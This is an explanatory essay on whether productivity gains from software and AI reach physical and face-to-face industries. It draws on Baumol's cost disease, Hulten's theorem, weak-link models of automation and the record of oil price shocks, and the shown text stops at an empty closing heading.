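# Do productivity gains from software spread to physical and face-to-face work? The comparison with oil prices and its limits

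## What it means for a productivity gain to spread

Productivity is the ratio of what people produce to what they use to produce it. It grows much faster in some kinds of work than in others. An hour of work on a grain farm produces many times as much food as it did a century ago, while a hairdresser gives about as many haircuts in an hour as one did two generations ago. Economists have long asked how rapid productivity growth in one industry affects others.

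Software-like technologies, such as software itself, the internet or an AI model, process information and cost almost nothing to copy. Some people expect them to reshape the whole economy because they make an input that every sector uses cheaper, as happens when the price of oil falls. Others doubt that cheap information helps a bricklayer or a nurse much. Part of the disagreement is about words, because a productivity gain can "spread" to another sector in more than one sense.

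### Output per hour, total factor productivity and cost shares

Labour productivity is output per hour worked. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Office of Productivity and Technology* handbook lists many things that can raise it, including better technology, more skilled workers, better management and greater use of inputs other than labour. For example, a bakery that buys a second oven may produce more loaves per hour worked without finding a better way to bake.

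Total factor productivity (TFP) is output relative to all measured inputs together, so that more or cheaper machines alone do not raise it. To calculate its growth, statisticians take the growth of output and subtract the growth of each input, weighted by that input's cost share, which is spending on the input as a fraction of the producer's total costs. The Bureau's formula ties the two measures together:

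growth in output per hour ≈ TFP growth + (capital's share × growth in capital per hour) + (labour's share × growth in the skill mix of the workforce)

Suppose equipment accounts for a third of the bakery's combined spending on labour and capital. Equipment grows by 6% and output by 5%, while hours and staff stay the same. The extra equipment explains two percentage points of the rise in output per hour, and TFP growth is the remaining three. Because TFP growth is a remainder, it includes the effects of better management and economies of scale as well as new technology, along with any error in measuring output.

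A general-purpose technology is one that people use widely, that keeps improving, and that prompts further inventions in the sectors that use it. The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg gave the term this meaning, now the usual one, in the 1990s. In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) compare the light bulb with the electric dynamo to show why wide use is not enough. Good lighting raised output per hour by making nearly all work easier. Once every workplace had it, the gain remained but growth returned to its old rate. The dynamo allowed firms to rearrange their factories and led to new products and processes, so it raised growth for longer. Baily and colleagues count writing, the steam engine and the computer as general-purpose technologies. They conclude that generative AI, which produces text, images or code, is one too, and add that economies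 have historically taken a long time to absorb such technologies.

### Three senses of "spreading"

Suppose a restaurant spends 2% of its costs on ordering and bookkeeping software, and the price of that software halves. The restaurant's costs fall by 1%. Diners benefit if the owner lowers prices, and "pass-through" is the economists' term for the fraction of a cost change that reaches the buyer's price. But the cooks and waiters serve no more meals per hour than before, because the improvement happened in the software industry. In this sense, a productivity gain spreads by making purchased inputs cheaper. The size of the effect depends on those inputs' share of costs, and Hulten's theorem gives the exact relationship for the economy as a whole.

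The gain is of a different kind if the owner uses the software to reorganise the kitchen and the same staff then serve 20% more meals per hour, because the restaurant's own labour productivity has risen. If wages make up a third of its costs, the cost of a meal falls by more than 5%, several times the saving from cheaper software.

A gain can also change nothing in the restaurant except the pay. The Incidental Economist's *The Cost Disease* illustrates this with a refuse collector. Her wages rise although she collects no more rubbish per hour, because otherwise she would leave for one of the better-paid jobs that productivity growth has created elsewhere. Households then pay for her raise through a higher bill for the same collection. "AI will raise nurses' pay" and "AI will make nursing cheaper" can both sound like predictions that a gain will spread, but the first implies a higher price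 for nursing and the second a lower one.

### The cost disease

The economist William Baumol worked out what happens when wages rise in an industry whose productivity has not improved. His 1967 paper, *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth*, divides economic activities by the role that labour plays in them. In manufacturing, labour is a means of making the product. A person who buys an air conditioner does not care how many hours of work went into it, so engineers can cut those hours year after year. In teaching or live music, the labour is for practical purposes the thing the customer buys. If a class grows to 50 pupils, output per teacher rises, but parents do not see that as an improvement. Baumol's musical example in the paper was a half-hour horn quintet, which takes two and a half hours of work, though the usual illustration today is a string quartet.

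Imagine an economy with 100 hours of work available, one wage for everybody and no costs besides wages. A factory worker makes one shirt an hour. Four musicians playing for half an hour work two hours in total, so a concert costs as much as two shirts. Then factory output rises to ten shirts an hour, while the quartet still needs its two hours. To keep the musicians from leaving for the factory, concert-goers must pay each of them the equivalent of ten shirts an hour. The concert now costs twenty shirts. Its price in factory goods has risen tenfold, matching the factory's gain, although the musicians play as well as before. Economists call this the cost disease. Services that improve slowly become more expensive because their wages must keep up with pay in fast-improving industries.

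People can still afford more of both. The table shows the economy before the change and two ways it might divide its 100 hours afterwards.

| | Hours in the factory | Hours of music | Shirts | Concerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 80 | 20 | 80 | 10 |
| After, with some workers moving to music | 70 | 30 | 700 | 15 |
| After, with eight shirts per concert as before | 29 | 71 | 286 | 36 |

In the middle row, people have nearly nine times as many shirts and 50% more concerts. The share of their income they spend on music also rises from 20% to 30%, which looks like a crisis to anyone who considers only spending. In an article for the magazine Policy Options, Baumol credited the economist Joan Robinson with the explanation. If productivity rises in every industry, however unevenly, every product takes fewer hours of labour to make, and those hours are its real cost. He applied this to health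 care, which on past trends would grow from 15% of the average American's income in 2005 to 62% in 2105. If real incomes grew by about 0.8% a year, the remaining 38% would still buy more than the other 85% did in 2005.

The reassurance applies to households on average. A household whose hourly pay still bought only one shirt would have to work twenty hours for a concert that once took two. *Revisiting Baumol's Disease*, a 2023 article, discusses how poorer households can no longer pay for personal services when income inequality grows. Baumol expected that governments would have to channel some of the money.

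The bottom row of the table shows what happens if people insist on the old proportions. Music then takes 71 of the 100 hours, and further progress in the factory adds less and less to total output. If factory productivity grows at 2% a year, the tenfold rise takes about 115 years, during which growth in total output falls from 1.6% to under 0.6% a year. No improvement in the factory can take this economy beyond 50 concerts and 400 shirts. The concert has become a weak link, a task that people cannot skip or replace and that limits the total however cheap everything else becomes. Coey (2025), who works through the same limit with houses and computer code, warns against taking too gloomy a view of it. An economy close to its ceiling would hardly grow, but in the shirt example it would be five times as rich as when it started.

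Fixed proportions are an extreme assumption, and Baumol did not think people would always keep to them. Some services become luxuries with a smaller market as their prices rise, and he named fine restaurants and made-to-measure clothes as possible examples. Other services acquire substitutes. He conceded that his division was "a matter of degree" and that the mass media had already created close substitutes for live performance. A recording draws listeners to a product that costs almost nothing to copy, without raising the output per hour of live performers. Coey adds that the more expensive a service becomes, the more an inventor can earn by replacing it. A software-like technology can therefore change a market for personal services without raising productivity in the industry that supplies them, and a study that looks only at that productivity will miss the change.

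### Physical does not mean stagnant

Outside software, the prospects for productivity growth differ between physical and people-centred sectors. A physical sector is an industry whose output depends on moving or shaping materials, such as farming, manufacturing, construction or transport. A people-centred sector is one whose output depends on workers being with customers, such as nursing, teaching or hairdressing. Baumol's argument for slow growth applies to people-centred sectors. It gives no reason to think that materials are hard to move with less labour, and productivity in farming and manufacturing has grown quickly for generations.

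The success of fast-improving industries is easy to overlook because it can make them a smaller part of the economy. Larry Summers, the former US Treasury secretary, explained why in an October 2024 interview excerpted by the blog Conversable Economist. When an industry improves fast, its prices fall, and unless buyers want much more of the product, its share of total spending falls too. People wanted only so much food, for example. Candle-making was an important industry in the nineteenth century, but lighting improved by 8 to 10% a year for many decades, and nobody now thinks of it as an important industry. Activities that take a fixed amount of human time gain share instead.

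Many businesses do both physical and people-centred work. A restaurant's kitchen staff turn ingredients into meals, while its waiters provide service that is part of what customers buy. "Physical" and "people-centred" describe the work an industry does, whereas "stagnant" is a judgement based on its productivity record, which is not always reliable.

### Why service output is hard to measure

Statisticians usually estimate an industry's real output by adjusting its sales for price changes. This works tolerably for steel, but badly where the product changes in ways that aren't reflected in prices, and not at all where there is no price. For government, households and many nonprofit bodies, American statisticians estimate output mainly from what the workers are paid. The Bureau of Labor Statistics acknowledges that this method tends to imply little or no productivity growth, and therefore leaves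 these activities out of its main business-sector figures.

British statisticians have the same difficulty with public services, which make up around 20% of the country's GDP. The UK Statistics Authority's *National Statistician's Independent Review of the Measurement of Public Services Productivity* (2025) lists defence and policing among the services whose output the official figures still set equal to their inputs, so their measured productivity growth is zero by definition. A police force could solve twice as many crimes on the same budget without any change in its measured productivity.

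Better measures can change estimates of productivity growth in public services. In March 2025 the Office for National Statistics (ONS) introduced new experimental output measures for the administration of social security, and its estimate of productivity growth there rose, the largest revision for any public service. For public services as a whole, that month's changes raised estimated growth between 2010 and 2019 only from 0.8% to 0.9% a year. Heys (2025), in *New Measures of Public Service Productivity*, estimates that with the latest methods British public sector output would have grown about half a percentage point a year faster since 1997, and sees this as a challenge to the belief that public services cannot improve. The estimate is evidence against the strong form of that belief, but it does not show that public services improve as fast as factories.

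Changes in quality are harder to measure. Official figures put productivity growth in American health care and social assistance at −0.4% a year from 1987 to 2018, against +0.9% for the whole economy. In *A Satellite Account for Health in the United States*, Cutler, Ghosh and colleagues (2020) argue that such figures miss much of what medicine produces. If a new pill replaces an operation, the accounts record less hospital care and more pharmaceuticals, but the saving does not count as a productivity gain in either industry. If a new operation lets patients live longer, the price index does not explicitly account for the extra years. They therefore treated each of 80 medical conditions as an industry and compared spending on it with the length and quality of patients' lives. By this measure, productivity in the care of elderly Americans rose 1.5% a year between 1999 and 2012, a period in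 which the official data show almost no change. Heart disease accounted for the largest gains, while spending on bone and joint disorders rose quickly with little benefit to patients.

These results depend on the dollar value assigned to longer life and on how much of it is credited to medicine. They also describe a different kind of gain from a factory's. A hospital whose patients live longer may still need the same hours of nursing, in which case its wage bill rises as Baumol predicted, while patients get more for the money. No single correction works for all services, either. *Productivity in the services sector*, an older Brookings paper, found "no central theme" to the measurement problem, because each industry had its own problems.

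### What to ask of each case

Oil, electricity, computers and AI reached different industries with very different results, and three questions go a long way towards explaining why.

How much a firm saves when an input gets cheaper depends on the input's share of its costs. If an input makes up 2% of those costs, getting it for free saves the firm only 2%, unless the firm also finds new uses for it.

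Whether a technology lowers the cost of a service depends on whether it replaces labour or only assists it. A program that writes up a nurse's notes may make her day easier and her records better, but it lowers the cost of care only if she sees more patients or the hospital needs fewer nurses. Otherwise, the cost of care keeps rising as her pay rises with everybody else's.

Whether a productivity gain spreads depends on what else has to change first. The restaurant in the earlier example gained little from cheap software until the owner reorganised the kitchen around it. In other industries the obstacle may be a building, a licensing rule, a machine that is not yet reliable, or customers who want a person in the room.

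## The cheap-input argument and its arithmetic

The case for expecting software-like technologies to transform every sector starts from costs. Set out in full, it has five steps:

1. Every sector uses information processing as an input.
2. The price of that input is collapsing.
3. Producers who buy it therefore have lower costs.
4. They cut their prices and sell more, find new uses for the cheap input, and reorganise their work around it.
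5. The whole economy changes as a result, including farms, building sites and hospitals.

Ghauri (2025) asks readers to imagine the oil price falling 300-fold in a year, and argues that the price of machine reasoning has fallen that much. His evidence is that the cost of scoring 75% on a reasoning test from the ARC Prize Foundation fell from about $200 to $0.67 in twelve months. *AI, War, Debt and Disorder*, an article in the newsletter Beyond the Cycle, contrasts oil with AI, calling the conflict in Iran a harmful supply shock and AI a helpful one. It adds that this contrast is too simple, because both shocks also affect demand and create winners and losers.

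*The Simple Economics of Machine Intelligence* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2016) develops the argument further by comparing AI with arithmetic. It describes AI as a fall in the cost of prediction, which it defines as using available information to fill in missing information. A bank predicts whether a payment is fraudulent, and a translation program predicts what a professional translator would have written. Since transport, farming, health care, energy, manufacturing and retailing all rely on prediction, cheaper prediction lowers costs in all of them. The paper's precedent is semiconductors, which made calculation cheaper. This first lowered the cost of work that already consisted of calculation, such as accounting. People then began to use calculation in work that had not involved it, such as photography, where digital cameras replaced chemical processes with arithmetic.

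They expect the same of prediction, and they expect the things people use with it to become more valuable. Agrawal used golf as an example in a podcast interview, Technology Policy Institute's *The Economics of AI* (2024). When clubs become cheaper, people buy more clubs and then want more balls. The things used with prediction include data, human judgement, and whoever or whatever acts on the result. In a care home, a program that predicts which residents are likely to fall is of little use unless a carer is free to help them. The carer's time becomes more valuable, which benefits the carer but doesn't make care cheaper.

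Much therefore depends on reorganisation. Agrawal distinguishes between adding a prediction tool to an existing business and redesigning the business around it. A taxi firm that gives its drivers a navigation app makes them somewhat more efficient. Uber used the same kind of app to let people drive passengers around London without the three years of study the city's taxi drivers need. In 2024 Agrawal saw the vast majority of companies adding tools to their existing businesses.

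A steep fall in the price of AI does not guarantee that firms will spend less on it. IMD's *AI keeps getting cheaper your bill keeps going up* gives an example in which the price of a unit of AI work falls from a dollar to ten cents, but a job that once needed one unit now needs fifty, so the bill rises from one dollar to five. The firm may still be getting good value for its five dollars, but then its gain comes from what it does with the AI, not from spending less.

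### Hulten's theorem

In 1978 the economist Charles Hulten proved a result that shows how much an improvement in one industry adds to the productivity of the whole economy:

growth in economy-wide TFP ≈ the sum, over all industries, of (sales share × TFP growth in that industry)

An industry's sales share, also called its Domar weight, is its total sales divided by GDP. If software makers' sales equal 2% of GDP and they become 10% more productive, the economy as a whole becomes 0.2% more productive. This is because software makers can now produce the same output with about 10% fewer resources, which frees resources worth 0.2% of GDP for other industries to use.

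The theorem uses an industry's sales, rather than only the value it adds to its materials, because a better process saves on materials as well as on labour and machines. The sales shares of all industries add up to more than 100% because materials are counted more than once. For example, the price of a car includes the price of its steel, so the steel counts in the sales of both the steel and car industries.

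Hulten's theorem poses a problem for the first step of the cheap-input argument, because it implies that the number of industries using an input doesn't matter. A productivity gain in making an input that two hundred industries buy has the same aggregate effect as an equal gain in one that a single industry buys, provided that total sales of the two inputs are equal. Every office has paper clips, but even a huge improvement in making them would have no noticeable effect on the economy, because their total sales are so small.

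The formula counts gains from reorganisation separately. If hospitals use cheap software to treat more patients with the same staff and equipment, their own productivity rises, and the formula multiplies that gain by hospitals' sales share, which is far larger than software's. The best case for the argument therefore rests on its fourth step.

The theorem assumes competitive markets in which prices reflect costs, and it is exact only for small improvements, so it is not exact for a 300-fold fall in price. If an input's share of spending stayed at 2% throughout such a fall, output would be multiplied by 300^0.02, an increase of about 12%. But an input's share usually changes as its price falls, and the gain in output depends heavily on whether the share rises or falls.

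### A care home with free software

Suppose a care home spends 65% of its budget on wages, 1% on software, and the rest on its building, food, energy and supplies. If all its software became free, its costs would fall by 1%. If the home passed on the whole saving, a resident who paid $1,000 a week would now pay $990.

Suppose that carers' pay rises by 3% a year to keep up with pay elsewhere. This adds nearly 2% to the home's costs each year, so about six months of pay rises cancel the whole saving from free software. That saving comes only once, because the price of software cannot fall below zero, while pay keeps rising. If the manager instead found a way to give the same care with 10% fewer hours of work, costs would fall by 6.5%.

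Productivity accounts would show no TFP gain at the care home from the free software. The home looks after the same number of residents with the same carers, building and amount of software, and only the software's price has changed. The gain appears in the software industry, which now produces more per unit of input. If the home responds by using more software, the accounts record more input, so its TFP stays roughly the same unless output rises by more than the extra software can explain. Its output per hour might rise, however, because each carer has more software to work with.

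A builder or a retailer can therefore benefit from cheap software for years while its own TFP stays flat. If statisticians miss an improvement in software quality, however, they underestimate how much software a care home uses and count any extra output from the better program as growth in the care home's own TFP.

### What happens when a task becomes free

The effect of a very large fall in an input's price depends on how easily that input and others can replace each other, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If an input becomes 10% cheaper relative to everything else, buyers increase their relative use of it by about σ × 10%. At σ = 1, the increase in use offsets the fall in price, so spending on the input remains the same share of the total. At σ = 0.5, halving the price raises the quantity by only about 41%, so spending on the input falls by 29%. When σ is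 below one, the inputs are complements, so a large amount of one cannot make up for a shortage of another.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, treat production as a set of tasks that are complements in this sense, and work out what happens if some of them become unlimited and free. With just two tasks, A and B, their equation for output Y is

Y^((σ−1)/σ) = a × A^((σ−1)/σ) + b × B^((σ−1)/σ)

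where a and b are fixed weights. When σ is below one, the exponent is negative, so the more people have of A, the smaller its term becomes. In a competitive market, each term's fraction of the total equals that task's share of spending. Let A's share be s. If A becomes unlimited, its term shrinks to zero, leaving a fraction 1 − s of the original total. Undoing the exponent gives the result:

new output ÷ old output = (1 − s)^(σ/(σ−1))

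Software accounts for about 2% of American GDP. If everything software now does became free and unlimited, output would rise by 0.9% at σ = 0.3, by 2% at σ = 0.5, and by 20% at σ = 0.9. At σ = 1 or above, the gain would have no limit, because people could replace any other task with software. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, a talk at Stanford, Jones (2026) used σ = 0.5 to conclude that "infinite software" would make Americans just 2% richer.

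Every other task is then a weak link. Jones gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up in 1986 because a rubber seal failed in the cold. Better engines would not have saved it. The economist Michael Kremer built a theory of economic development on that accident, and Jones applies the same idea to computers. He notes that a desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, yet its user is not 100 million times more productive. The machine calculates in an instant, but a person still has to decide what to calculate. Agrawal and colleagues expect judgement to become more valuable for the same reason, since it is the weak link and therefore scarce.

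The 2% is what people spend on the things software does now, and the infinite-software calculation makes those things free without letting software do anything else. An AI model that can write a contract or diagnose an illness takes over tasks that belong to the wage bill. Jones and Tonetti therefore repeat the calculation for all cognitive work, meaning anything a remote worker could do with a computer. Workers receive about two thirds of GDP, and if half of that pays for cognitive work, s is one third. Making all cognitive work free raises output by 19% at σ = 0.3 and by 50% at σ = 0.5. At σ = 0.9, output would be 38 times as large. An error in σ therefore matters much more for cognitive work than for software alone, where the gain is fairly small at all three values.

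Jones and Tonetti derive their formula "assuming no other changes", so it leaves out anything that the workers and machines that used to do the free tasks could produce elsewhere. If they moved to the remaining tasks and were as productive there, output would rise by a further factor of 1/(1 − s). The table shows output after the change as a multiple of output before.

| Share of spending that goes on the tasks that become free | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.5, with workers and machines moving to other tasks |
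|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.04 |
| One third | 1.19 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| Half | 1.35 | 2 | 4 |
| 95% | 3.6 | 20 | 400 |

When people in the economy of shirts and concerts insisted on fixed proportions, the whole gain came from such moves. The last column is too optimistic as a forecast, because an accountant whose work has become free will be a worse nurse or electrician than the people already doing those jobs, at least for some years. But the basic formula is too pessimistic, because it leaves the accountant idle.

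### How strong are the weak links?

Nobody has measured σ pair by pair for the thousands of tasks in an economy. Jones and Tonetti choose 0.3, relying on estimates of a related number, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. They cite Gechert and colleagues, who reviewed many studies and argue for an average of 0.3, and two more recent papers with values of 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat these figures as upper limits because firms hand more tasks to machines when machines become cheaper, which makes capital look easier to substitute for labour than it is when the division of tasks is fixed.

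Their other evidence is the share of American business income that goes to the owners of computer equipment and related technology. It rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s but has fallen to 3.0% since 2000, even though the amount of computing has grown enormously. One would expect the share to fall along with the price of computing if σ is below one.

By contrast, IMD reports that companies have so far been spending more on AI models during the steepest price declines in the industry's history. On its own, that would suggest an elasticity above one. But the computer share also rose for a while, as firms were still finding uses for computers, and an estimate of σ from the 1995 to 2000 figures would have been wrong. A few years of spending on a new technology are not enough to establish the elasticity, and economists can't rely on older estimates to predict what will happen if machines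 learn to do things that only people could do when the data were collected.

The history of industries also fits the idea that their products are complements. If people could easily have replaced slow-improving services with cheap manufactured goods, spending would have moved towards the goods, and the cost disease would have done little harm to growth. In a 2008 study of American industries from 1948 to 2001, the economist William Nordhaus found that those with slow productivity growth had rising relative prices and falling relative output, and that the shift towards them had lowered productivity growth across the economy.

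In a 2019 paper that extends Hulten's theorem to large changes, David Baqaee and Emmanuel Farhi estimate that the shift in sales toward slow-improving industries took 20 percentage points off the total growth of American TFP between 1948 and 2014, because fast improvement elsewhere counted for less. The same mathematics implies that losing an essential input reduces output more than an equal improvement raises it.

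Spread over 66 years, 20 percentage points is roughly 0.3 points a year. Jones and Tonetti put TFP growth in American private business since 1950 at an average of 1.2% a year, so the drag is substantial but did not stop growth. It may also be smaller than it appears, because official figures miss some of the improvement in services such as health care. The measure also gives less weight to a product as it becomes cheap. In Coey's example of an economy that produces only houses and computer code, overall growth is the sum of each product's growth multiplied by its share of spending. If code output grows at 10% a year and accounts for half of spending, it contributes five points of growth. Once code has become so cheap that it accounts for only 5% of spending, the same growth contributes half a point, even though people still have all the code.

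### Handing over more tasks

The table suggests that larger gains could come from making more tasks cheap. Under the basic formula with σ = 0.5, making a third of the economy's tasks free raises output by half, and making 95% of them free raises it twentyfold. Once a task is very cheap, making it cheaper still adds almost nothing. Making another task cheap removes a weak link, and each removal raises output more when fewer weak links remain.

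In Jones and Tonetti's account, a firm gives a task to a machine once the machine becomes cheaper than a worker. The two cost the same at that point, so the firm gains only afterwards, as the machine improves faster than the worker would have. They estimate that most American TFP growth since 1950 would not have happened if machines had improved just as fast but taken on no new tasks.

Suppose a machine for lifting the care home's residents out of bed costs as much per lift as two carers do, so buying it saves nothing this year. If the machine becomes 5% cheaper each year while carers' pay rises by 3%, after ten years a lift by machine costs less than half as much as a lift by carers. Rising pay, which drives the cost disease, is part of what makes the machine worth buying.

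It is harder to say whether automation keeps spreading or stalls after the easy tasks. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models machines that become better at a task by collecting data on it. When tasks are complements, extra output from the easy ones adds little, so investment goes disproportionately to the tasks where data are scarce. In the model, automation of new tasks then outweighs the Baumol effect of better machines on tasks already automated. This result assumes that machines can learn any task given enough data, which may not be true of tasks such as lifting a frightened resident.

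Some tasks may be hard to automate for a long time. Jones and Tonetti's examples are helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class. If such tasks make up 5% of the economy and are never automated, output can still grow to several times its present level, but growth eventually slows to the rate at which people get better at those tasks. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) disputes the premise. Jones extrapolates from a century in which machines took over about 2% of the remaining tasks each year. At that pace, people would still be doing half of today's human tasks in 35 years. Bayesian Investor expects automation to come much sooner because AI will be more general than earlier machines. Knowing σ would not settle this disagreement, because it is about what AI will be able to do.

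### Obstacles outside software

Something other than a lack of capable machines may be holding an industry back. In *Heretical thoughts on AI* (2023), the economist Eli Dourado asked why computers and the internet had not made four large industries more productive. In housing, he blamed land-use restrictions, which are a matter of local politics. In energy, anyone who wants to build a wind farm, a pipeline or a transmission line faces years of permit applications, public opposition and lawsuits. In transport, he noted that the government had opposed cutting even one person from the crews of cargo trains. In health care, it had taken a pandemic to bring in modest telemedicine, and the cost of clinical trials had risen from $10,000 to $500,000 per patient, an increase he attributed mostly to the industry's own dysfunction.

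The industry he was sure AI would disrupt was the media, where nobody needs a permit to publish. But he put the media at perhaps 2% of global GDP, which limits the effect on overall productivity, as Hulten's theorem implies. He also doubted that people want much more content. He guessed that he already had about a million times as much as in his childhood in Portugal, when there were two television channels, and that another millionfold increase might not change his life at all.

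Dourado accepted that digital tools had helped. Sensors guide drilling in shale fields, and engineers design better turbines and aircraft on computers. He also thought that drugs offered a way round the shortage of skilled labour in medicine, because a few pills can replace an operation. But he argued that the main obstacles lay elsewhere, and that removing a minor obstacle does little for an industry while the main one remains. His one-sentence dismissal of robots on building sites, as needing too much capital, is less persuasive because both the technology and its price can change quickly.

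The best reply is that scarcity encourages invention. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that in Jones and Tonetti's model a new idea raises productivity on all tasks in a fixed pattern, whereas real inventors have a strong incentive to work on the bottlenecks. He adds that AI is becoming something like a digital worker in software engineering. If the number of such workers can grow as fast as people invest in them, labour, the slow-growing input behind most of the weak links, may become less scarce. His earlier point about the rewards for inventing substitutes also applies. Coey has not built a model of this, and he concedes the economists' rule that "it takes a model to beat a model".

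His reply works better against some of Dourado's obstacles than others. If bricklaying is expensive because robots are clumsy, whoever makes a better robot can sell it to every builder. But no invention can create more land in the middle of a city. And when housing is expensive because a town forbids flats, the profit from changing the rule goes mainly to landowners, who may have fewer votes than the neighbours who oppose the change.

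Software sometimes leads governments to change their rules. Ride-hailing companies entered a trade that cities had protected with licences and examinations, and won so many customers that many cities changed those rules. Dourado had once expected the internet to disrupt American estate agents in the same way, since buyers could now find houses themselves. In 2023 agents were still taking nearly 6% of the price of most homes, and because house prices had risen, their commissions in dollars were higher than ever.

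## Oil prices from 1973 to 2026

The price of oil, the usual comparison for cheap software, has risen and fallen steeply several times since 1973. Economists therefore know a good deal about how such changes affect businesses that buy a lot of oil and those that buy almost none.

### An airline, a plastics maker and a hairdresser

Fuel accounted for 25.4% of airlines' operating costs in 2025, according to their trade association, IATA (2026). If the price of jet fuel halved and nothing else changed, an average airline's costs would fall by nearly 13%. Many airlines would not get the full saving immediately because they fix the price of some of their fuel in advance (hedging).

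Fuel prices usually move less than crude oil prices because they also cover refining, distribution and taxes. Baumeister and Kilian (2016), in *Lower Oil Prices and the U.S. Economy*, allowed for this when they checked how much of a price change reaches American drivers. Between June 2014 and March 2016, crude oil made up about 51% of the price of petrol on average, and the cost of crude fell by 68%. Full pass-through would have made petrol 35% cheaper, but it became 47% cheaper. Over four episodes since 2007, they found roughly complete pass-through for both price rises and falls.

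Many plastics makers in Asia and Europe use naphtha, a liquid refined from crude oil, as their raw material, while American producers rely more on ethane, which comes from natural gas. Two companies that sell the same plastic can therefore have very different exposure to the oil price.

A hairdresser buys little oil. Suppose it accounts for 1% of her costs, through deliveries, shampoo bottles and so on. If its price halved, she could take ten cents off a $20 haircut. Cheaper oil affects her more through her customers' budgets. American households devoted about 3.2% of their spending to petrol in June 2014, and its real price then fell by 45%. Baumeister and Kilian calculate that this freed about 1.1% of household income for other spending, even after some extra driving. Some of that money may go on haircuts, which would raise the hairdresser's income. She would still cut hair no faster, so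 her output per hour would rise only if the new customers filled time when she used to be idle.

Cheaper oil seems to have affected most industries more through their customers' budgets than through their own costs. Baumeister and Kilian compared industries' share prices after June 2014 with the American market as a whole. Restaurants and hotels beat the market by 8 percentage points a year and retailers by 14, although neither group uses much oil. Rubber and plastics companies, which use a lot of it, beat the market by only 4 points, and chemical companies fell behind. Airlines beat it by 15 points, but they gained from higher demand for travel as well as from cheaper fuel. Baumeister and Kilian conclude that economists can safely neglect the effect of oil prices on American firms' costs.

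Share prices are imperfect evidence for this, because a haulier that passes its whole fuel saving on to customers earns no extra profit. Cheaper haulage should then have led people to ship more, but the tonnage that American trucks carried stayed on its earlier trend. Even with oil, the lower production costs in step three of the cheap-input argument were a minor part of what happened.

### Why shortages hurt more than abundance helps

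Under Hulten's theorem, a 1% gain in productivity at making an input raises output by as much as a 1% loss lowers it. This symmetry does not hold for large changes when the input and everything else are complements.

Baqaee and Farhi (2017), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, the working-paper version of their extension of Hulten's theorem, derive a formula for an economy in which workers cannot move between industries. For an input with a 2% share and an elasticity of substitution σ of 0.5, it reduces to

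new output ÷ old output = 1 ÷ (0.98 + 0.02/A)

where A is the productivity of the industry that makes the input, as a multiple of its old level. If productivity rises tenfold, the bottom of the fraction is 0.982 and output grows by 1.8%. If productivity falls to a tenth, the bottom is 1.18 and output shrinks by 15%.

The reason is that the input's share of spending changes with its supply. As the input becomes scarce, buyers bid up its price and its share rises from 2% to 17%, so each further loss does more damage than the one before. As it becomes abundant, its share falls to 0.2%, and further gains hardly matter. The table compares this case with two others.

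| Change in productivity | Input's share stays at 2% (σ = 1) | σ = 0.5, workers cannot move | σ = 0.5, workers can move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times higher | +4.7% | +1.8% | +2.8% |
| Twice as high | +1.4% | +1.0% | +1.2% |
| Half as high | −1.4% | −2.0% | −1.6% |
| A tenth as high | −4.5% | −15.3% | −8.1% |

A shortage does less harm if workers can switch to producing the scarce input. With crude oil they mostly can't, at least for some years, because new wells take time to develop and adding workers to an existing well doesn't raise output much.

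In an essay for the EconomicDynamics Research Agenda (2021), Baqaee compares the American electricity industry with the retailer Walmart. Each has sales of about 3% of GDP, so they are equally important under Hulten's theorem. If Walmart ran into trouble, shoppers would go to other stores and its share of spending would fall, whereas trouble at power stations would sharply raise both the price of electricity and its share of spending. How a product's share changes therefore indicates whether the economy can manage without it.

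A barrel of crude oil cost about $3.50 in 1972, $11 in 1974 after the exporters' cartel OPEC restricted supply, and $37 at the peak in 1980. World spending on crude oil rose from 1.8% of GDP in 1972 to 7.6% in 1979. To estimate the damage, Baqaee and Farhi first measured the shortage by comparing the growth of world crude production from 1973 to 1980 with its usual rate. They found a cumulative shortfall of 13%.

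If oil's share had stayed at its 1972 level of 1.8%, the 13% shortage would have reduced world output by 1.8% × 13%, or 0.23%. But the share rose as the shortage grew, so a better estimate divides the shortage into many small steps and weights each by oil's share at the time. The average of the first and last shares, 4.7%, approximates this well and raises the estimated loss to 4.7% × 13%, or 0.61%.

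Baqaee and Farhi acknowledge that the 13% is open to dispute, but the ratio between the two estimates does not depend on it. The rise in oil's share magnified the shortage's effect about 2.6 times. If the shortage alone caused that rise, σ between oil and everything else must have been only about 0.08. Even with this magnification, 0.61% is a small loss for a decade remembered for its oil crises. The calculation leaves out lost jobs and cancelled investments, so the full loss was probably larger.

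### The price falls of 1986 and 2014–16

Saudi Arabia then flooded the market to protect its sales, and by 1986 oil's real price and its share of world GDP were back to about their levels before the crisis. The real price collapsed again in 2014, falling by 66% in less than two years. American economic growth rose only from 1.8% to 2.2% a year, though many people had expected cheaper oil to give it a boost.

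Baumeister and Kilian estimated that household spending responded to lower oil prices about as strongly as past experience suggested, raising GDP by a total of 0.7%. Investment outside the oil industry added another 0.2%. But shale had made the American oil industry much larger since 2008. The industry's investment, which had been growing by 7% a year, fell at a rate of 48% a year after June 2014, cancelling nearly all of the stimulus.

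They also checked several other explanations and found that households had not saved the windfall or used it to pay off debts. They found little sign that the oil industry's trouble had spread to banks or to other firms' investment. A slowdown in the world economy did hurt American exports, and they estimated that growth would have been about 2.5% without the slowdown. Hamilton (2016), in *Comments on "Lower Oil Prices and the U.S. Economy"*, agreed that there had been little net stimulus.

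The 1986 fall in oil prices had been about half as large, and oil investment had dropped less, but Baumeister and Kilian judge that the economy responded in much the same way. Cheaper oil helped buyers both times, but it also hurt producers, and the United States produced a great deal of oil.

### The dispute over asymmetry

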